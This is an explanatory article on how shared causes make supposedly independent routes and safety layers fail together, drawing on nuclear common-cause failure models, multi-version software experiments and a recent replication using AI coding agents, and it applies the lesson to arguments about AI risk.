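# Correlated failure among supposedly independent routes in AI risk and timeline arguments

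## What does it mean for routes to be independent, and why does it matter?

Redundancy means having several routes to an outcome, or several protections against it, when one would be enough. Engineers build it into aircraft and power stations, where a spare pump or computer takes over when the first one breaks. Arguments about artificial intelligence also rely on it. Some writers hold that very capable AI, or an AI catastrophe, is likely because it could come about in several ways. Others hold that an AI system is safe enough to use because several protections would all have to fail before it did serious harm. Having more routes or protections strengthens these arguments, but by less when they tend to succeed or fail together.

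A traveller who has to reach an airport can take a train, a bus or a taxi. Any of them will do, so three options look much better than one, but a snowstorm can stop all three on the same morning. A householder fits three locks to a front door so that a burglar has to defeat every one of them, but if the keys are all on one ring, a thief who steals the ring can open all three. The snowstorm and the key ring are common causes, which are single conditions that change the chances of several routes or protections at once. The snowstorm makes the hoped-for arrival less likely than the number of options suggested, and the key ring makes the feared break-in more likely than the number of locks suggested.

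### Two shapes of argument

In a disjunctive argument, an outcome is considered likely because any one of several routes would be enough to produce it. In a conjunctive argument, the outcome occurs only if several conditions all hold. The reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each. Joseph Carlsmith models existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions, while Nate Soares models the risk as a set of conditions, any of which could cause catastrophe. A conjunctive outcome is at most as likely as its least likely condition, and a disjunctive outcome is at least as likely as its most likely route. Real cases often mix the two, as when a disaster follows if A and B both hold, or if C holds alone.

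The same list can be conjunctive or disjunctive, depending on the outcome in question. A burglar getting in is a conjunctive outcome because every lock has to fail, while the house staying secure is disjunctive, since one working lock is enough.

### Independence and common causes

Two routes are independent if learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other fails. Routes can be dependent even if neither affects the other. Mercury falling in a barometer does not cause a storm, but anyone who sees it fall should expect one, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

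The philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a general principle from cases like this one. If two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then an earlier common cause explains the excess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through one of his examples with numbers. The two leading actors of a touring theatre troupe usually eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each actor then has an 80% chance of falling ill; on other nights the chance is 10%. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.89% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3% of nights, about two and a half times as often. Once someone knows whether the food was bad, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that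 the other is, because all of the dependence comes through the food.

Two routes can be correlated because they rely on the same premise. Suppose that two routes to advanced AI both require that systems keep improving as developers add compute, the computing power used to train, test and run them. Nobody knows whether that will hold. If one route fails, that is some evidence against the premise, which makes the other route less likely to succeed, even if the two teams have never shared a machine or a funder. Physical links matter too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision pipelines.

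Correcting for one common cause may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when events share two common causes, they stay correlated through the second even after we account for the first. Events can also be correlated because they overlap by definition. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, a dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one, so the two hits are correlated without a common cause to explain it. Two routes on a list are correlated in this way when their descriptions partly cover the same event.

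### The formulas, with two examples

Both formulas start from marginal probabilities. A marginal probability is the probability of one event, averaged over everything that might happen to the others. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the marginal chances that each route succeeds, and q₁, q₂ and so on for the marginal chances that each protection fails. If the items are independent, then

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

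P(all protections fail) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

At full dependence the items succeed or fail together, and the multiplication drops out. If every route has the same chance p, then the chance that at least one succeeds is just p. If every protection has the same chance q of failing, then the chance that all fail is just q. (With unequal chances, the limits are the largest p and the smallest q.)

Suppose five routes each have a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 67%. If they always succeed or fail together, the probability that at least one succeeds is 20%, the same as for a single route.

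If a house has three protections that each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail together, that figure rises to 10%, and the householder is no safer with three protections than with one.

Treating fully dependent routes as independent overstates the chance of success a little more than threefold here, while the same mistake with protections understates the chance of total failure a hundredfold. The gap widens as the lists grow. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so adding more 20% routes can never overstate the answer by more than a factor of five, but each added protection that fails 10% of the time makes the calculated chance of total failure ten times smaller. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of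 the time would all fail together only once in ten billion if they were independent.

Most real lists fall between full independence and complete dependence, and even a little dependence can make protections much more likely to fail together. Suppose that one time in ten some common cause makes all the items share a single fate, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that at least one of the five routes succeeds falls from 67% to about 63%, a change that few forecasters could detect. The chance that all three protections fail rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, eleven times as high, because even a rare joint failure is much more likely than three independent failures at once. Engineers commonly measure this kind of dependence with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its duplicates. When staff of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC,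 assess a deficiency in one component, they routinely adjust the probability that the same deficiency has affected all its duplicates, and in their experience this is often a substantial part of the risk.

For a list of three or more items, checking that each pair is independent is not enough. Two fair coin tosses give an example with three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Each event has a 50% chance, and any two of them are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an eighth, but all three events happen together a quarter of the time, because two heads always match. The product formulas need each item to be independent of every combination of the others.

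### Which way dependence pushes

In general, positive dependence lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds and raises the chance that all protections fail, as long as each item's marginal probability stays the same. These two effects are equivalent because the chances of "at least one works" and "all fail" always add up to 100%. In the theatre troupe example, shared meals raise the chance that both actors are ill from 2.89% to 7.3% and lower the chance that at least one is ill from about 31% to about 27%.

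Mathematicians have proved the rule for association, a strong form of positive dependence defined in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). Components are associated if every pair of quantities that never go down when a component's state improves has a covariance of zero or more. Roughly, this means that one quantity is never systematically high when the other is low. The proof uses the fact that the chance that two components both work equals the product of their separate chances plus their covariance, which is never negative under association. Adding components one at a time extends the result to any number, and applying the same argument to failures gives the other half of the rule.

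*STK3405*, Huseby and Dahl's lecture notes for a University of Oslo course, applies this to two kinds of system. A parallel system works as long as one of its components does, and wrongly assuming independence overestimates its reliability. A series system works only if every component does, and the same mistake underestimates its reliability. Lists of routes and stacks of protections are parallel systems. A conjunctive argument for catastrophe is a series system in which "working" means that catastrophe occurs. If its conditions tend to hold together, multiplying their marginal probabilities underestimates the probability of catastrophe.

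Huseby and Dahl add that when a system is neither purely parallel nor purely series, there is no general way to tell whether wrongly assuming independence makes an estimate of risk too high or too low. A full account of AI risk usually combines parallel and series parts. Suppose that catastrophe requires at least one dangerous route to open and all the protections to fail. A common cause among the routes lowers the probability of catastrophe, while a common cause among the protections raises it, as does a condition that both opens routes and disables protections. The net effect depends on the size of each.

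Dependence can also be negative. When one route fails, money and effort can shift to another, making that route more likely to succeed. At least one success is then more likely than it would be if the routes were independent.

### The chain rule

It does not follow that multiplying probabilities is a mistake. The chain rule of probability states that, for any events A, B and C with a chance of happening together,

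P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and this is exact whatever the dependence. Independence comes in only when somebody puts the marginal probabilities of B and C in place of the conditional ones. Return to the three protections that each fail 10% of the time. Suppose that when the first has failed, the second fails half the time, and that when both have failed, the third fails 80% of the time. All three then fail 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8). Multiplying the marginals would have given 0.1%.

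The rule also applies to the failures of routes. Someone might give the first of five routes a 20% chance of success, the second 10% if the first fails, and each of the other three 5% if all the earlier ones fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 38%, compared with 67% for five independent routes at 20% each, even though each route can still have a marginal chance of 20%.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, follows the rule correctly. It describes four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity from destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity might ban the research; powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment); or people might reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us (oversight). The paper compares these layers to four coin tosses,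 in which humanity tosses the next coin only if the last one came up tails. Each probability it multiplies is therefore conditional on all the earlier layers having failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is about 66%.

The arithmetic there doesn't assume independence, but it does require accurate conditional probabilities, which are hard to estimate. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the argument, Grossi (2025) keeps the formula but questions the 50% chance of success given to oversight. If AI becomes very powerful, the best way to oversee it may well be with other AI, but those methods are unavailable once alignment has failed. Grossi supposes that they made up half of oversight's chances, so oversight succeeds only 25% of the time and the chance of destruction rises to 9.375%. Grossi describes this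 as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50% above the original 6.25%. A further adjustment, for oversight methods that work by banning research, raises the result to 10.4%.

These figures are at best illustrative, because they rest on assigning equal probability to options one knows nothing about, a principle Grossi concedes is controversial. They also conflict with the commentary's assumption that alignment guarantees the success of AI-based oversight. If alignment has a 50% chance, those methods alone would account for the entire 50% originally given to oversight. Even so, someone who assigns 50% to each layer in turn has probably not considered the world in which the earlier layers failed.

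People make the same mistake with conjunctive arguments. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Two remaining stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%, according to the reference entry *multiple stage fallacy*. A low figure in advance may have been reasonable. The error was more likely in the estimates for the later stages, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the one Silver had in mind at the start. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who named the fallacy, who puts this failure to use conditional probabilities first among its causes. His advice to give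 up the method altogether seems too strong, since the chain rule is a theorem and the fault in Silver's case lay in the numbers. But it is a fair warning that people rarely manage to suppose the earlier steps have happened before they estimate the next one.

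## How do engineers calculate the effect of a shared cause?

To apply the chain rule to a pair of backup pumps, an engineer needs to know how likely the second pump is to fail once the first has failed. Nuclear engineers have worked on this since the 1970s, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. They use the term common-cause failure when several components fail through one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling it to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US regulator published in 1975.

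Engineers mostly estimate dependence between failures of pumps and valves from records of past failures. Software engineers seldom have enough records for a given program, so they have also modelled why separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

### Root causes and coupling factors

NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's main guide to the subject, published in 1998, distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason a component failed, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that cause. For example, if a maintenance manual specifies the wrong grease for a pump bearing, the error in the manual is the root cause. The coupling factor is that one crew follows the same manual for both pumps in the same week.

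The two call for different remedies. Correcting the manual removes the cause. Servicing the pumps three months apart leaves the manual wrong but gives staff a chance to notice the first ruined bearing before they ruin the second. The difference matters because nobody can list every root cause in advance, but an engineer can walk round a plant and see which components share a design, maintenance crew or cooling water.

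The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was largely a failure of this second kind of precaution. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Its emergency diesel generators started as designed, and each reactor also had batteries for its instruments and some of its valves. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. Afterwards only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators could still supply power, and units 1, 2 and 4 had also lost battery power. The reactor cores in units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

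The tsunami was the root cause, and the main coupling factor was location, since most of the generators and much of the switchgear stood in basements near the sea. Two of the lost generators were air-cooled, so they did not need the seawater pumps that the others relied on. The flood left these two intact, but they could not supply the reactors because water had reached the switchgear that connected them.

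Nuclear engineers use the term defence in depth for several layers of protection, all of which have to fail before harm occurs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, in which the layers are "independent and redundant". The power supplies at Fukushima were redundant but not independent, because a single flood could disable nearly all of them.

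### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model in the mid-1970s. The model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect all its duplicates at the same time. β is the fraction of failures in the second group.

Take a safety system with two channels, meaning two duplicate sets of equipment, either of which can do the job. Each channel fails with probability q when the plant needs it. A shared cause accounts for βq of this, and when it occurs both channels fail. Each channel also has a probability (1 − β)q of failing by itself. Those separate failures are independent, so they coincide with probability ((1 − β)q)². Adding the two ways of losing both channels gives

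P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

(This ignores a negligible overlap, in which the shared cause and both separate failures happen at once.)

If q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the shared term is 0.001 and the other term is 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 if the channels were independent. So when one failure in ten has a shared cause, losing both channels is almost eleven times as likely, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of double failures. The chance that at least one channel works falls only from 99.99% to 99.89%.

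With n channels, the square becomes an nth power:

P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The power shrinks quickly as n grows, but βq stays where it is.

| Channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

The second channel makes total failure about nine times less likely. The third reduces the remaining risk by only 7%, and the fourth by almost nothing. However many channels the designer adds, the probability of total failure cannot fall below βq, which here is 0.001. Going below that limit requires better channels or a weaker link between them. For instance, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the two-channel probability to about 0.0002, which is lower than a hundred channels could achieve at the original β.

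### A shared cause in a fault tree

Engineers usually put these numbers into a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. An AND gate means that all the events feeding into it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

For the two channels, the unwanted event at the top is "both fail". Beneath it is an AND gate with two branches, "channel A fails" and "channel B fails". Under each branch is an OR gate. Channel A fails if it breaks down by itself (event A) or if the shared cause occurs (event C), and channel B fails if it breaks down by itself (event B) or if C occurs. The same event C therefore appears in both branches, and logic simplifies the tree:

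(A or C) and (B or C) = C or (A and B)

The system can fail in two minimal ways. The single event C has probability βq, and the pair A and B has probability ((1 − β)q)². Together these give the beta-factor formula again. An analyst who works up the tree one gate at a time can easily get q² instead, the figure for independent channels, because each OR gate gives about q and the AND gate multiplies the two. This calculation treats the two appearances of C as different events, so including the shared cause in the diagram makes no difference to the result.

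Some shared causes should appear in the fault tree as separate events. If a single cable powers both pumps, the analyst can estimate how often cables of that type fail and add the cable's failure to the tree. The beta factor then covers shared causes that nobody has identified or that would take too long to list. Analysts have to exclude the cable's failures from the records used to estimate β, or they will count them twice.

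Digital control systems make this distinction harder. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, note that engineers use "common-cause failure" both for duplicate controllers that fail together and for one controller whose failure disables several pieces of equipment. They recommend including the dependence on a single controller explicitly in the plant model, because a connection shown on the wiring diagram doesn't need a statistical allowance.

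### Causes that disable only some of the channels

The floor at βq comes from the assumption that a shared cause always disables every channel. This is reasonable for two channels, where only one other channel could fail. With four pumps, it is often too pessimistic, because a bad batch of bearings may have gone into only two of them.

The multiple Greek letter model drops this assumption. Fleming and others developed it in the early 1980s, and it appears in Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues' 1989 guidebook, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*. The model keeps β as the chance that a component's failure is shared with at least one other component. It adds γ, the chance that a shared failure extends to at least two others, and δ, the chance that a failure extending to two others also extends to a third. The probability that a single shared cause disables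 every channel is βγq for a three-channel system and βγδq for a four-channel system.

Suppose that q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, as before, and that γ and δ are both 0.5. Including the small contributions from separate failures that happen to coincide, the probability that all channels fail is about 0.00051 with three channels and about 0.00025 with four. The risk no longer has a floor, but each extra channel only halves it here, whereas an independent channel would divide it by a hundred. If γ and δ are both 1, the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

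These letters describe what happens to a given component, but plant records usually describe events. A typical entry might state that two of three pumps failed to start one morning because of a clogged intake. Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the alpha-factor model in 1987, as O'Connor and Mosleh recount in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, and it uses event counts directly. Let n₁ be the number of events in which exactly one component failed, n₂ the number in which exactly two failed, and so on up to the size of the group, m. Then

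αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

so αₖ is the fraction of failure events that involved exactly k components.

In a hypothetical set of 100 failure events among groups of three pumps, one pump failed in 95 events, two failed in four events, and all three failed in one. The alpha factors are fractions of events, in this case 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. β is the fraction of component failures that are shared. The 100 events contain 106 pump failures (95 + 8 + 3), of which 11 were shared, so β is about 10%. Using the sum of the last two alpha factors, 5%, as β would underestimate the dependence by about half.

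### Where the numbers come from

Early nuclear studies often used a β of about 0.1 when they had no better figure. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, assessors instead use a checklist to award points for such things as physical separation, different technologies and staff training, and the total determines β. For a pair of channels, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that make the decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry the decisions out. Where one working channel is enough, the 2010 edition multiplies β by 0.5 for three channels and by 0.3 for four, as a simple allowance for causes that disable only some of them. The points are based on structured engineering judgement rather than a count of failures.

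Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause events at US nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For each event, analysts judge how many components failed and why. They adjust for group size, because an event among four pumps does not translate directly into an event among two. They then combine the evidence for each type of equipment with a prior, a starting estimate drawn from a wider set of components. The prior has the most influence where there have been few failures.

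One of the resulting estimates, from Ma and colleagues, is an α₂ of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. For a pair of pumps, about one failure event in 93 therefore involves both. This converts to a β of about 2%, far below the old generic figure of 10%. Even so, if each pump fails 1% of the time, both fail together about three times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

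α₂ also varies with the cause of failure. Among pump failures with environmental causes, such as heat, vibration or debris, it rises to 0.0347. It is 0.0194 for human errors and 0.0152 for errors of design, construction or manufacture. Across all equipment, the priors for environmental causes are two to three times the general priors, while those for faults internal to a component, such as wear, are about half the general priors. The idea of a coupling factor would lead us to expect this, since a hot room heats all the equipment in it, while a worn bearing usually affects only one pump.

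The prior also depends on the type of equipment. For strainers, which filter debris out of the water supply, it is two to three times the general prior, and for pumps it is 40–70% below the general prior. An engineer who used the pump prior for strainers would get an estimate of dependence several times too low, even though both priors come from the same industry and database.

Plant operators have objected to using a single figure for all causes. If heat has disabled one pump, for example, the NRC assesses the event using an α₂ that also includes human and design errors, which had nothing to do with the failure. The laboratory has produced separate figures for each cause, which would address the objection. But Ma and colleagues prefer, for now, to separate the data by type of equipment, because the database's categories of cause often fit the deficiency under investigation poorly and the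 figures for each cause mix failures of dissimilar equipment.

Recorded common-cause events have also become rarer, falling from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Complete failures, in which the whole group was lost, fell from five a year to one every two years. This is presumably good for the plants, but it makes dependence harder to measure, and Ma and colleagues think future estimates may need a new method. Their next update is planned for 2026 and uses data from 2011 to 2025.

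An estimate also depends on which components the analyst groups together. An NRC report describes a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same causes, usually because they are alike in such things as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. It warns that the uncertainties can also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. This could happen with equipment in different reactor units on the same site. The database counts events within a unit, and applying its figures across units would probably exaggerate the dependence in most cases, because the links between units are weaker. Idaho National Laboratory plans to test this with a separate study of diesel generators, water pumps and strainers. But at Fukushima one wave reached every unit, so a weak link in ordinary conditions is little guide to what happens in an extreme flood.

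### When some inputs are harder for everyone

Programs do not wear out. A program that fails on a certain input will generally fail on it every time until somebody corrects the fault. The randomness in when it fails comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. Running two copies of the same program therefore doesn't protect against its faults. The usual alternative is to have separate teams write different versions to the same specification.

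Regulators' wording on catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight-control software is usually taken to allow no more than one in a billion flight hours. That rate is hard to demonstrate for a single program. Three versions that each fail once in a thousand hours would meet it together if their failures were independent, because their failure rates could then be multiplied.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, worked out what is wrong with this. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each have written the program. For any input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of their programs that would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. The average of θ over the inputs that arrive in use is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails.

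Now choose two programs from the population independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one program has no effect on the choice of the other. Averaging over inputs gives the average of θ², and since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The rate of joint failure equals the prediction only if every input that arises in practice is equally difficult. This holds even though the teams never spoke to each other. The versions also need not make the same mistake, because the model counts two different wrong answers to the same input as a joint failure.

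Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with coins. Each of two coins has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time (the average of 0.16 and 0.36), not the 25% expected if they were independent. The extra percentage point is the variance in the chance of tails across the two conditions.

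The variance matters far more when failures are rare. In a distribution that Eckhardt and Lee considered plausible for redundant software, almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while the hardest inputs, one in every 100,000, cause a tenth of all programs to fail. A randomly chosen program then fails on about one input in 5,000. By the formula, two programs both fail on about six inputs in a million, nearly 150 times the rate for independent programs. Each failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the probabilities in the chain rule rise from 0.02% for the first program to 3% for a second when the first has failed, and 4% for a third when both have.

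Eckhardt and Lee calculated failure rates for systems that take a majority vote among several versions. On the same distribution, five versions reduce the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, while independence would predict a reduction of more than five orders. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. If 60% of programmers get some input wrong, voting makes failure on that input more likely, and adding versions raises the probability further. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is, on average, at least as good as a single version as long as no more than half of the programmers get any given input wrong.

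The beta-factor model is close to a special case of the Eckhardt–Lee model, with x as the conditions a pump faces instead of the input to a program. If a small fraction βq of conditions disable every pump, and all the others are equally difficult, then p² + Var(θ) is almost exactly βq + ((1 − β)q)². The Eckhardt–Lee model also covers conditions that make failure more likely but not certain. When one working version is enough, adding versions can therefore keep lowering the probability of system failure, down to the probability of conditions under which every version would fail.

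The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that the population might produce, so a particular pair can fail together less often. Two programs whose faults affect entirely different inputs will never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee also stated that their distributions were assumptions, since nobody had yet measured how difficulty varies in critical software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a well-known experiment with separately written programs the following year. In contrasting software with hardware, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that hardware components fail mostly through independent physical deterioration. That now seems too optimistic, because the NRC's analysts record design errors among the shared causes of failure in pumps and valves.

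### Using different methods on purpose

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, all the teams draw on the same pool of habits and training. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, this model covers teams that are free to choose how they work, while a later model covers teams whose managers require them to work differently from one another. Littlewood and Miller (1989) presented the later model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

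Suppose one team uses method A and another uses method B, perhaps with different programming languages and different algorithms. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and its own average failure rate, p_A and p_B. By the same reasoning as before,

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the coin example, if one condition gives the first coin a 40% chance of tails and the second a 60% chance, and the other condition swaps those chances, both coins land tails 24% of the time.

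Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair, with one version built by each method, fails together no more often than the average of two unmixed pairs, one built with method A and the other with method B. This follows from expanding the average of (θ_A − θ_B)², which cannot be negative. Mixing therefore cannot make joint failure more likely if the two unmixed pairs would be equally reliable, but if method B is much worse than method A, two versions built with A may still be the better choice.

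Littlewood and Miller describe a method as a series of decisions and show that teams which make different decisions are likely to produce versions that behave differently. They also find the best way to divide the methods among the versions for some systems that need only one working version. For a two-out-of-three vote, they find no equally simple rule without assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

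In theory, two versions could therefore fail together less often than independent ones would, but an engineer would have to demonstrate this in each case. Two methods can look very different on paper and still have trouble with the same inputs, for example because the specification is ambiguous there. Littlewood and colleagues concluded in a 2001 review of the field that using different versions is clearly more reliable than using a single one, but that researchers disagreed about how much more. They added that the dependence in a particular system is hard to measure.

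## Do different teams and AI models fail on the same problems?

The most direct way to measure dependence between separately written programs is to have many people write the same program and count how often their versions fail together. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) did this with 27 students at two American universities. The students worked from one specification, the document that sets out what a program must do, and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program, for a hypothetical anti-missile system, took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

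Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with a trusted reference program's. The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one in a thousand inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of those.

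About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Two students, for example, had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and each overlooked one of the two arrangements in which they do. This made one program fail 37 times and the other 231 times, and the second failed every time the first did. But a shared fault may cause few shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, yet this made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Conversely, Knight and Leveson note in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the program.

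Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and his former students had blamed the result on casual programming by students. They answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any the critics had published, and that a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs had also rejected independence. They had claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, not that running several versions was useless.

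### The same experiment with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own work. The team used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. They gave each combination the 1986 specification word for word and asked for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

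Of these programs, 27, more than half, then handled all million inputs correctly. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agents reduced this overlap only a little. Among pairs of the 21 programs, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%).

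Most of the joint failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees these are the same circle, but for a long, flat triangle they are very different. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this fault would report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

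The fault changed the output on only 419 of the million inputs, so a program with the fault had about a 92% chance of passing all 200 entry tests.

### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible sets of three programs and took each set's majority answer. Mean failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three, and 11,844 sets never failed. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful in practice.

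About four-fifths of the improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of the roughly 18,600 failures across all 48 programs. The published counts imply that it shared 419 of these with 17 other programs and failed alone the other 10,050 times. In a set of three, the other two programs outvote it whenever it fails alone. The other 47 programs average 173 failures each, and sets of three drawn from them average about 123.

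Voting can do little about a fault that many of the programs share. The counts are consistent with a group of 18 programs that all have the circle fault and fail on the same 419 inputs. A program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of belonging to this group. Of the 17,296 sets of three, 5,406 (31%) contain at least two of its members, so the faulty programs form a majority on those inputs. Only 46 other sets failed at all.

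For comparison, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how the students' programs would have performed if they had voted in threes, with and without the worst program.

| Programs | Mean failures per million, one program | Mean failures per million, majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students | 698 | 37 | 19-fold |
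| 26 by students, without the worst | 354 | 32 | 11-fold |
| 48 by AI agents | 387 | 131 | 3-fold |
| 47 by AI agents, without the worst | 173 | 123 | 1.4-fold |

Voting helped the students' programs far more, even though their joint failures exceeded the expected number by a larger factor. One reason is that the bad AI program raises the expected number for the AI programs. Without it, independence predicts about 31 joint failures, while the observed number stays at 429. The other reason is that the AI programs failed together in larger groups. In nearly half of the students' joint failures, only two of the 27 programs were wrong, while nearly every joint failure among the AI programs involved the same 18 of 48. Counting the inputs on which two or more programs fail misses this difference in group size, which affects how well voting works.

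Voting did limit failures, since no set of three failed more than 419 times. That helps a user who can't tell good programs from bad ones. But all 11 Codex programs that entered the experiment passed every test, so a user who happened to choose Codex would have done better without voting. The experiment also used only one specification and one attempt per combination, and another run might have produced a different number of programs with the circle fault.

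### Many problems and many models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. Each model wrote programs in five languages with three prompt styles, making five attempts per combination. The team discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs.

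The measure accounts for how often each program fails. Two programs that fail four and five of ten tests would share two failures on average if their failures were independent (4 × 5 ÷ 10). On ordinary inputs, about two-thirds of pairs shared significantly more failures than that. The average score was higher on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. But there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the score rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same, so the extra tests may explain much of the increase.

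Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how often a majority of the programs would pass every test if failures were independent, and compared the predicted gain from voting with the actual gain. Five-way voting raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the predicted gain, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95. The fraction was nearly the same for three-way voting, at 43%.

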